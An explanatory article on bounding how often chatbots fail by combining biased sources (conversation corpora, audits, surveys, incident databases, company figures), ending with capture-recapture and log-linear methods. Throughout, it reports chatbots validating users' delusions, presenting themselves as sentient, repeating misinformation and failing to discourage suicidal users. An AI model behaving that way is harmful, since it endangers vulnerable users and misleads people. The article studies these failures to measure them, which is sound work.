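# Combining Biased Outside Sources to Bound How Often Chatbots Fail

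## What is a chatbot failure rate, and why estimate it from several sources?

A chatbot failure rate is the number of times a chatbot fails in a defined way, divided by the number of times it could have failed that way. The failure might be an invented court case, a wrong drug dose, or a reply that encourages a suicidal user. Epidemiologists call the divisor the exposure. For chatbots, the exposure is usually a count of messages, conversations, or weekly active users.

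The companies that run chatbots can count both numbers from their logs. Outsiders have to work from public sources: collections of real conversations (corpora), tests that grade a chatbot's answers to chosen prompts (audits), surveys of users, and incident reports, each of which records one alleged harm, usually from a news story, a court filing or a complaint. Each type of source is skewed in a different way. Statisticians who count war deaths or hidden disease have long worked with sources like these and have methods for combining them. Using those methods to put a range on a chatbot's failure rate first requires defining exactly which rate is meant.

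### The unit changes the answer

In a hypothetical week, 1,000 people each hold five conversations with a chatbot and get ten replies per conversation. Ten of the 50,000 replies are bad, and all ten fall in four conversations that two people had. The failure rate is then 0.02% of replies, 0.08% of conversations, or 0.2% of users. If the ten bad replies had gone to ten different people, the rate per user would have been 1%, with the rate per reply unchanged. Converting one rate into another therefore requires knowing how failures cluster, which outsiders mostly don't know.

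Real figures show the same effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The definition for messages is broader, yet the percentage is a third as large. A person who sends one message with explicit signs of suicidal intent in a week counts fully toward the percentage of users, while their other messages that week lower the percentage of messages.

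The percentage is lower for messages than for users, but the absolute number is higher. National Review quotes a working paper by economists at Harvard and OpenAI that counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million ChatGPT users in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user. At that volume, 0.05% of messages is nine million messages and 0.15% of users is about one million people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October, which raises the number of people to 1.2 million, the figure in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

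Both percentages measure what users express, not how often ChatGPT fails. A message that mentions suicide is an occasion on which ChatGPT could respond badly, so the percentages estimate exposure. The 0.15% of users belong in the denominator of a failure rate, and the numerator is the number of them whom the chatbot failed.

OpenAI's announcement gives mostly relative figures for the quality of replies. The company estimated that it had cut the rate of responses falling short of its own standard in self-harm conversations by 65%, which could mean a fall from 40% to 14% or from 2% to 0.7%. The absolute figures all come from test conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult ones about self-harm, the updated model met the standard 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warned that the error rates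 do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people, to get 108,000 failures a week, would therefore be a mistake. In its system card for a later model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI placed such tests nearer to a "worst case" and kept them separate from measurements on live use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) again reports relative improvements on hard cases and gives no new figure for how often such conversations occur. Meanwhile, the number of users has grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it above 900 million a week.

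The exposure figures are uncertain too. OpenAI cautioned that, with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would give a prevalence of 0.05% even if no user ever mentioned suicide. Graders also disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians OpenAI asked to judge responses in these areas agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. A stricter panel could find a different failure rate in the same logs, so even full access to a company's data would leave some uncertainty.

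### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Public databases now hold thousands of reports of AI harms, but a rising total doesn't by itself show that the systems are getting worse. Michael Santoro (2026) explained in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, it could mean that the systems are failing more often, that people report more, that detection has improved, or that twice as many people use the systems.

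Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, sorted the causes into three factors, which one can write as a product:

reports = (failures per unit of exposure) × (exposure) × (share of failures that someone reports)

Suppose a chatbot's failure rate halves over a year while its use triples and journalists become twice as likely to report any given failure. The number of reports triples (0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3), even though the chatbot has become safer.

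The division works for self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California must report their collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven, so a regulator can compute crashes per million miles. Abraham and colleagues had no comparable measure of exposure for deepfakes, so they used the number of stars that eight leading deepfake projects had collected on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, giving older stars less weight. The data for chatbots fall somewhere between these two cases. Companies occasionally announce total users but seldom publish how many of those users were in a situation where a particular failure could happen, so the October 2025 figures are valuable despite their flaws.

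Comparing incident counts with usage helps only partly. The insurance study *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) built one index of AI usage and another of incidents, and found that usage is rising substantially faster. That finding held up under many variations of the calculation, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate is falling. The incident index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, and the study itself treats it as a very noisy signal. The third factor in the product, the chance that a failure gets reported, also remains unknown. If reporters lose interest in familiar kinds of failure, reports will grow more slowly than usage even if the systems don't improve.

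A percentage computed from an incident database is not a failure rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as talk. Among the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI did the acting, 81 (24%) involved harm to a real party. This share of records depends heavily on who files them. Of the 487 records, 285 came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues state outright that the registry cannot supply failure rates.

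### Fixing the question before combining data

A failure rate is hard to estimate when the denominator is missing, and also when there are several to choose from. Santoro listed three possible denominators for AI in hospitals: every output a model generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. The same harms give a different rate with each one. Averaging percentages from sources that use different denominators therefore produces a meaningless number.

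*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a question template called SORT to prevent this: "Among *S* that *O*, how many *R* per *T*?" *S* is the subject, the people or conversations at risk. *O* is the opportunity, whatever exposes them to the harm. *R* is the risk event, the harm being counted, and *T* is the timeframe. The answer is a number of failures, and dividing it by the number of subjects exposed gives the rate.

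In their worked example, Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations between US users and chatbots (*S*) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (*O*). They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them (*R*) per calendar year (*T*), and they answer by chaining published figures together. This wording excludes conversations on other topics, such as recipes, from the denominator, so the rate will be far higher than a rate across all conversations. It also counts failures to discourage, so graders need a rule for how much discouragement is enough.

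The wording also leaves some cases unclear. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an audit in which it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. It found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Analysts have to decide whether such a user is seeking support before they start counting, because deciding afterwards could tempt them to choose the answer that gives the rate they prefer.

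Putting published figures into this form shows how little they have in common:

| Source | Among what | Event counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users active in a week | User shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages | Message has explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| Transluce | Simulated conversations, newest models | Chatbot reinforces delusions or mania | about 2–36%, depending on the model |
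| Kumar and colleagues | Public records in which a generative system acted | A real party suffered harm | 24% |

Only the Transluce row gives chatbot failures as a share of conversations. That share is 36%, but Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use could still be tiny.

### Sampling error and bias

Even when the question is clearly defined, an estimate can miss the truth because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error comes from chance in which conversations end up in the sample. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. Bias is a systematic gap between what a source measures and the truth. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that bias would persist in an infinitely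 large study. *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?* adds that pooling several studies does not remove it.

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't necessarily reduce bias, as two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India show when checked against official vaccination records. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the larger survey typically had about 25,000 respondents and the smaller about 2,700. If both had been simple random samples, chance would have put their estimates off by at most about 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points respectively, 95% of the time. Instead, the larger survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37% and the smaller by 14%.

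Chatbot data carry the same risk. Kumar and colleagues computed a conventional 95% interval of 20–29% for the 24% share of harmful records in their registry. When they removed the ten websites that had contributed the most records, the share rose to 40%, well outside the interval. The interval correctly accounted for sampling error but not for which websites happened to be publishing.

The main reason to use several sources is that bias in one source can be detected only by comparing it with outside data. A corpus that over-represents cautious users looks consistent however large it grows. India had vaccination records to compare against. Outsiders have no such benchmark for chatbots, so they must compare imperfect sources with one another, which works only if the sources are not all biased in the same direction.

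### Statistical terms

Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the chance of the other. Suppose a chatbot fails 1,000 times, newspapers cover 100 of the failures, and court filings describe 50, or 5%. If appearing in one source is independent of appearing in the other, court filings would also describe about 5% of the failures that newspapers covered, so about five failures would appear in both.

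The odds ratio measures how far the two sources are from being independent. Suppose 20 failures appear in both the newspapers and the courts, 80 only in the newspapers, 30 only in the courts, and 870 in neither. The odds that a newspaper case is also a court case are 20 to 80, and the odds for the other failures are 30 to 870. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 7.25, whereas independence would give 1. This calculation requires the number of failures that neither source recorded, which in practice nobody has counted.

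A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. An auditor who finds 20 failures in 400 randomly drawn conversations estimates a failure rate of 5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 8%. With 2,000 failures in 40,000 conversations, the interval narrows to about 4.8% to 5.2%. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* stresses that a conventional interval covers only random error.

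Bayesian methods start with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the analyst sees the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. If an analyst thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% and then finds four failures in 100 random conversations, the posterior probability of the 5% rate is about 92%.

### Three ways to combine the sources

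When sources list individual cases, capture-recapture uses the overlap between their lists to estimate how many failures no list recorded, but it requires an assumption about how the lists depend on one another. When sources share no cases, evidence synthesis combines them in one model, with a bias parameter for how far each source is from the true rate. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes how analysts can set the plausible range of each parameter from expert knowledge and validation studies. Bounds show the range of rates that are possible under stated assumptions, instead of a single best estimate. Kumar and colleagues took a similar approach when they assigned every record with a disputed label first one way and then the other. They found that, among records where an agent acted, the share that were harmful had to be between 27% and 42%.

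## What does each kind of source see, and what does it miss?

Whichever method combines the sources, the work starts with how a failure gets into each one and which failures never do.

### Conversation corpora

LMSYS-Chat-1M holds one million conversations from April to August 2023, collected from visitors to two public websites for trying out AI models. On one of them, Chatbot Arena, people compare models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the 777,453 English conversations for abuse of the chatbot by users. They warn against treating their rates as rates for everyday use, because these visitors came to probe and compare models.

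Their results show that a rate can depend strongly on who uses the model. The share of conversations in which a user wrote harassing messages ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. The models differed most in the first message, which users write before the model has replied, so most of the gap came from the kind of user each model attracted rather than from the model provoking people. Failure rates probably depend on the users too. People who try to get harmful advice will get it more often than people who don't, so LMSYS-Chat-1M probably overstates how often chatbots give it. It could either overstate or understate how often they make ordinary factual mistakes. The models are also more than three years old.

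WildChat's users came through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. They agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which they could read through Microsoft Research. By the end of their study period, simple fact lookups made up 49% of tasks in Copilot but 17% in WildChat. Generating text made up 12% of tasks in Copilot and 55% in WildChat. Dividing factual errors by all WildChat conversations could therefore understate the rate for Copilot's users, because a smaller share of WildChat tasks are fact lookups.

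WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot, and heavy Copilot users completed more of their tasks than light users did. This suggests that WildChat understates failures for ordinary users, but the evidence is weak. An AI model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. WildChat's later months also contain large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, which seem to come from software doing bulk jobs such as translation rather than from people having conversations.

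A third corpus, ShareChat, consists of conversations that users made public through a link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a release with 129,584 conversations, including 94,086 from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. *ShareChat* (2025) acknowledges that people probably share what they consider appropriate or valuable. That would leave out many failures, though some people also post a chatbot's absurd answers because they are funny.

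An analyst can't assume that reweighting a corpus to match the mix of topics in ordinary use removes its bias. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to tell, from users' messages alone, which of seven datasets a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. They then selected subsets of three of the datasets, matched on topic, task, style of follow-up and length. Classifiers could still tell any two of them apart 75–83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Matching had lowered their accuracy by only three to six percentage points. Nobody has shown that the remaining differences affect failure rates.

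Smaller collections come from volunteers. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, respond to vulnerable users. Users of Character.AI and Replika donated 553 transcripts, and 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. This filter removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts and 18% of the Replika ones, so it also changed the mix of chatbots. Donors chose which transcripts to share and may have withheld the most embarrassing ones. A few very long conversations dominate the Replika data, where the mean transcript length is 564 turns and the median is 30, so a failure rate per turn would mostly describe a handful of people.

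*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and it excludes logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, but that percentage describes conversations in which things had already gone wrong. The participants were also very heavy users, with an average of about 20,600 messages each in their logs. Even if users wrote only half of those, an average ChatGPT user, at 26 messages a week, would need more than seven years to write as many. Such logs are the best public evidence of how long conversations go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

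### Audits

Auditors know the denominator exactly because they asked every question themselves. They can also prepare the right answers in advance. But an audit finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of the questions, but also recurring weaknesses. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. Ten weeks of daily testing would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is plenty for measuring how much a chatbot's answer to one question varies from day to day, but repeating the same 22 questions for longer wouldn't show how the chatbots handle other questions.

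Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online, and several models repeated the misinformation. Most people's questions don't concern a current hoax, so the failure rate on these prompts will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use. Transluce's audit, which used simulated users in crisis, is biased in the same direction.

Audits can also underestimate how often chatbots fail. Moore and colleagues found that messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, or in which someone declared romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. An auditor who asks single, clearly worded questions will miss failures that take hundreds of messages to develop.

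### Surveys

Surveys reach people whose chatbot conversations nobody publishes. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* draws on answers from 5,153 US adults in August 2025, from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Among those who get news from chatbots, about half said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. A year later the figure was 57%, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Between the two surveys, the share of adults who ever get news this way grew from 25% to 35%, so the second group includes many people who weren't in the first, and the rise doesn't establish that chatbots got worse.

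The larger difficulty is that a survey like this counts people who have seen errors, and that number depends on how much they use the chatbot. The same survey result can therefore fit very different failure rates. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, independently of one another. Someone who asks 50 questions then has a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Someone who asks ten questions has the same chance if the chatbot is wrong 9.6% of the time, almost five times as often.

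People also have to notice an error before they can report it. In the 2025 survey, 29% of chatbot news users weren't sure how often they saw inaccurate news. Among users under 30, 59% said they saw it at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. Younger people may get more inaccurate news or be quicker to spot it, but the survey can't separate the two explanations. Unnoticed errors lower the reported figure, while accurate news that readers wrongly disbelieve raises it.

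Other surveys ask what people did about bad answers. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 US adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used chatbots or similar tools. Of these users, 51% had abandoned a particular chatbot because of poor or inaccurate performance, and 66% said they checked answers against other kinds of sources. The remaining third presumably catch fewer errors. People who gave up chatbots altogether after a bad answer may no longer count as users, so the 51% may understate how many people have abandoned a chatbot for this reason.

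### Incident reports

A chatbot failure becomes an incident report only after four steps. Someone must suffer harm, or nearly so, and must connect it with the chatbot. A journalist or lawyer must then take up the case, and someone must enter it in a database. If a tenth of the cases reaching each step passed it, the database would contain one failure in 10,000. The real proportions are unknown, and they surely differ between a failure that contributes to a suicide and one that gives a wrong train time.

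The AI Incident Database is a public collection of this kind. Anyone can submit a news story through a web form, and editors review it. An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and a "plausible argument" that harm occurred is enough for inclusion. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. The incidents include Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, so anyone studying chatbots has to pick out the relevant ones. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors, so the contents of the database depend partly on what a few people happen to read.

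Reports can also come directly from the people affected. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website. They judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those (49%) the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. This percentage covers only people who came forward to report harm, and the researchers state that their study can't estimate prevalence.

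What a report contains also depends on who files it. About half of the 185 accounts came from the affected users and the rest from relatives, partners, friends and others. The share describing a loss of insight, meaning that the user no longer recognised that something was wrong, was 38 percentage points higher in the second group. All four deaths by suicide necessarily appear in second-hand accounts, so a form open only to users would have missed them.

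Older reporting systems deal with gaps in any one source by collecting reports from several. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central channel, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that someone else also filed. The best-known databases for chatbots depend on volunteers, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the share of incidents they capture.

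### Company statements

Companies decide which figures to publish and how to define them. Most of what they have released concerns exposure, like OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. Moore and colleagues cite another example, Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective", for instance because the user wants emotional support. The two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations.

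Companies are cautious even in research papers. Hicke and Tomlinson could release their code and labels for WildChat but not the Copilot conversations, and they reported several Copilot measures only relative to the first day of the study or to the least active users. From such measures, an outsider can learn that something rose by half but not what level it started from. Companies also have an interest in reporting low failure rates, so a published rate is more likely to be too low than too high. OpenAI's scores on deliberately hard test conversations are an exception.

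### Which sources could name the same case?

For each source, the table shows whether a failure rate computed from that source alone would probably be higher or lower than the true rate in ordinary use.

| Source | Unit | Selection | Likely direction of bias | Names cases another source could name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Messages, conversations | People testing and comparing models | Too high for harmful advice, unclear for factual errors | No |
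| WildChat | Messages, conversations | People who trade their data for free access | Probably too low | Almost never |
| ShareChat | Shared conversations | Users who publish a link | Probably too low | Rarely, if someone else cites the same link |
| Donated companion transcripts | Turns, transcripts | Volunteers, then the researchers' filter | Unclear | No |
| Logs from people reporting harm | Messages | Users with delusions who came forward | Far too high | Sometimes, through press coverage |
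| Fact-checking audits | Answers | Questions the auditors chose | Usually too high, but too low for slow-building failures | No |
| Surveys of news users | People | Random sample of adults | Too low for unnoticed errors, too high for false alarms | No |
| Support-group reports | Affected people | Users and relatives who fill in a form | Far too high as a share, too low as a count | Only with the group's help |
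| AI Incident Database | Incidents | News coverage, then submission by volunteers | Too low as a count, and tilted towards severe harm | Often |
| Company statements | Users, messages, conversations | Whatever the company publishes | Probably too low for failures | No |

The last column matters most for capture-recapture, and most of its entries amount to "no". The failures an audit finds occur in the auditor's own tests. When a chatbot gives Full Fact a wrong answer, no member of the public receives it, so no corpus or news story could contain the same failure. In anonymous surveys, people report how often something happens, but the surveys don't record each occasion.

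Corpora contain individual occasions, but without enough detail to recognise them in other sources. According to *RAW* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither timestamps nor user identifiers. WildChat has timestamps and a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which can link some conversations to each other but not to a person in a court filing. Corpora sometimes share whole conversations because one includes the other. For example, WildChat's 4.8-million release includes the earlier one-million release, so a case that appears in both was not found independently by two sources.

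Entries in the incident databases often name companies, victims and dates, so they can be matched across databases. Some of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues read had also told their stories to the press, so their cases could appear in a database too. Moore and colleagues got some of their logs from the Human Line Project, which also supplied the 185 reports, so the same person could be in both studies. Only the Human Line Project could check for this overlap, because it removed identifying details before sharing either set.

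### How sources come to share a bias

There are several reasons why sources might all lean the same way.

News coverage is the most obvious influence that these sources share. In the AI Incident Database, a single incident can have as many as 58 reports attached. Other databases draw on the same press coverage, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the web for news of AI incidents. One widely read story can therefore put a case into several lists within days, while cases that no journalist hears about are left out. Moore and colleagues also found some of their participants through the press, either from a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions or by referral from journalists. Press stories, chat logs and support-group reports partly describe the same people, so they may look like more independent evidence of delusions than they are. A failure that the user never questions, such as a slightly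 wrong drug dose, is unlikely to appear in any of the three.

A shared grader can have the same effect on datasets with no users in common. Moore and colleagues and Chu and colleagues both used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label their messages. When Chu and colleagues checked its labels against their own, it had missed about two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user to outside help. If it puts 100 replies in that category, and 85 to 92 of those labels are right, the true number is about 250 to 320. A study that counted missing pushback as a failure would overstate the failure rate, and a second study with the same grader could appear to confirm the result. One remedy is to repeat some of the grading with a different model. Chu and colleagues repeated some of theirs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the same label for 76% of chatbot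 replies, and their main results held.

The choice of grader can change a rate severalfold. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes with labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that flags toxic content. Zeng and colleagues compared its harassment and hate flags with those from their own list of hostile phrases. The classifier flagged 16,484 user messages and the phrase list flagged 31,755, but both flagged only 3,240 of the same messages. Together they flagged 3.0% of user messages. After checking samples of the flags, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of all user messages contained real mistreatment of the chatbot. A rate based on the supplied labels therefore includes the classifier's errors. These errors matter less when comparing models, since the same classifier graded all of them, but they can make the overall rate badly wrong.

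Publishing an audit's questions can make them unreliable for later audits. Full Fact printed its 22 questions together with model answers, so a company could correct only those 22. Other auditors who reused the questions would then all record the same misleading improvement. Full Fact's reports don't document a company doing this. Publication also doesn't guarantee a fix. In the August analysis, chatbots repeated false claims both before and after Full Fact had written about them.

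Bias can also pass from a corpus into an audit. Researchers increasingly test chatbots with simulated users, which are AI models trained to write as people do in a corpus. Suh and Chang trained simulated users on different datasets and had them talk to the same chatbots. The chatbots' scores, and the gaps between chatbots, varied substantially with the dataset. If an audit's simulated users were trained on WildChat, its results aren't an independent check on failure rates estimated from WildChat.

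Nearly all of these sources share a bias toward English. Zeng and colleagues, Suh and Chang, and Moore and colleagues kept only English conversations. Pew surveyed Americans, as did Rainie and Anderson. Full Fact's questions covered British rules and politics, and 69% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from North America. If chatbots fail more often in Hindi or Portuguese, the estimates from these sources could all agree and still be too low for the world as a whole.

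## How does capture-recapture estimate the cases that nobody recorded?

For chatbots, the lists used in capture-recapture are mostly incident databases, court filings and support-group reports. The method estimates only the number of failures, so to get a failure rate, an analyst must still divide that estimate by an exposure figure from another source.

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish. According to CHANCE's *The Statistics of Genocide*, Petersen published the calculation in 1896 and Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930, so statisticians call it the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For people or events, appearing on a list takes the place of being marked.

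### Two lists

In an invented example, a news-based database (list A) holds 60 cases in which a chatbot harmed someone, a collection of court filings (list B) holds 40, and 12 cases are on both. List B therefore caught 12 of A's 60 cases, or 20%. If B catches the same share of all cases as it does of A's cases, then its 40 cases are 20% of the total, and the total is 200. With M for the number on both lists and N for the unknown total:

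M / A = B / N, so N = A × B / M = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the lists contain 88 different cases: 48 only on A, 28 only on B, and 12 on both. The other 112 are on neither. Multiplying the two "only" counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same number directly (48 × 28 / 12 = 112).

An estimate that divides by a number as small as 12 is sensitive to chance. Had eight cases matched instead of 12, the total would have come out at 300. Had 16 matched, it would have been 150. Four matches too few add 100 to the estimate while four too many remove only 50, so on average chance pushes the estimate upwards. With no matches at all, the formula gives no answer. Chapman's version reduces this bias by adding one to each count:

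N = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (M + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

The variance formula in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives this estimate a standard error of about 38, and so a rough 95% interval of 118 to 265. The interval depends on the assumption that B catches the same share of A's cases as of all cases.

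### What has to be true

*Multiple Systems Estimation*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), sets out four assumptions behind the two-list estimate. HRDAG uses these methods to estimate how many people died in wars and under repressive governments.

The population has to be fixed, so that both lists draw on the same set of cases. If list A covered 2025 and list B covered 2026, they would share no cases, however thorough they were. Deaths in a past war easily meet this condition, but living populations are harder to keep fixed, as Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A comparative analysis of methodological practices used in capture–recapture population size estimation*. They linked ambulance, hospital, prescription and death records to estimate how many people in New York State had opioid use disorder. They advise against treating death records as an ordinary list,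 because someone who has died can't appear on another list afterwards.

The estimate depends on correct record linkage. In the example, missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267, while wrongly linking three extra pairs would lower it to 160. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019) note in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* that duplicates within one list also inflate the estimate. If five of A's 60 entries were duplicates, removing them would lower the estimate from 200 to about 183.

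Equal catchability is much harder to achieve. It requires every case to have the same chance of getting onto a given list. Suppose that there are really 400 cases, of which 100 are severe and 300 mild, and that both lists catch severe cases far more often. Within each group, the two lists are independent:

| | All cases | On A | On B | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 28 | 11.2 |
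| Mild | 300 | 20 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The list totals are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 200, half the true number. Most of the missing cases are mild.

An analyst who knows which cases are severe can estimate each group separately and add the estimates, which statisticians call stratification. In the table, this gives the correct total, 100 plus 300. HRDAG stratifies by place, time, perpetrator or type of victim, and researchers studying the war in Peru used 59 geographic strata. But each split leaves smaller counts. When the expected overlap is 0.8, the actual overlap will often be zero, and the formula then fails for the mild cases, where it is most needed.

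Some cases can be more likely to be recorded than others without biasing the estimate, as long as the traits that affect inclusion in one list are unrelated to those that affect inclusion in the other. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes, in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, imagine one organisation that mostly records victims who lived near its headquarters and another that mostly records older victims. If age is unrelated to distance from the headquarters, the two-list estimate is still valid, even though neither list is representative.

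The last assumption is that the lists are independent. If journalists find cases by reading court filings, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If people who talk to journalists avoid lawyers, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Making the second list a simple random sample, drawn without regard to the first, guarantees independence. Doerfler and colleagues used this design to count recurrences of breast cancer among patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported some recurrences, and the second list came from a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. Because this second list was random, the hospital reports did not need to be representative.

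### Three lists

In the first example, the odds ratio between the lists is 12 × unseen / (48 × 28). An odds ratio of 1, which means the lists are independent, gives the 112 unseen cases, while an odds ratio of 2 would give 224. Two lists alone aren't enough to determine which odds ratio is right.

A third list supplies some of the missing information. Among the cases on list 3, an analyst can count how many are on both list 1 and list 2, only on list 1, only on list 2, and on neither. These four counts can be used to calculate the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2, but only for cases on list 3. Analysts usually then assume that the same odds ratio holds for the cases that list 3 missed.

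Statisticians write this as a log-linear model:

log m = u + u₁i + u₂j + u₃k + u₁₂ij + u₁₃ik + u₂₃jk + u₁₂₃ijk

Here i is 1 for cases on list 1 and 0 for other cases, and j and k do the same for lists 2 and 3. The number m is how many cases the model expects with a given combination. For cases on lists 1 and 2 but not 3, for example, i and j are 1 and k is 0. The other terms have these meanings:

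- u is the logarithm of the expected number of cases on no list, since every other term vanishes when i, j and k are all 0. This is the unknown that matters.
- u₁, u₂ and u₃ describe how much each list catches. Raising e to the power u₁ gives the ratio of cases on list 1 alone to cases on no list.
- u₁₂, u₁₃ and u₂₃ describe pairwise dependence. Raising e to the power u₁₂ gives the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 among cases that list 3 missed, so u₁₂ is zero if those lists are independent there and positive if they tend to catch the same cases.
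- u₁₂₃ is the three-way interaction. Raising e to the power u₁₂₃ gives the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 among cases on list 3, divided by their odds ratio among cases that list 3 missed.

The model has eight terms, but three lists provide only seven counts. Analysts therefore usually set u₁₂₃ to zero. As Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, this makes the two odds ratios equal. Writing n₁₁₀ for the number of cases on lists 1 and 2 but not 3, and so on, the estimate becomes:

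unseen = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

Every pair of lists can now be positively or negatively dependent, to any degree. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, therefore describes log-linear models as using a weaker notion of independence.

Analysts often set some of the pairwise terms to zero as well. A model with fewer terms gives a narrower interval, but its estimate is biased if the dropped dependence was real. HRDAG has usually fitted the possible models and kept the one that scores best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra terms. Bradley and colleagues instead averaged over many models, giving more weight to those that the data supported.

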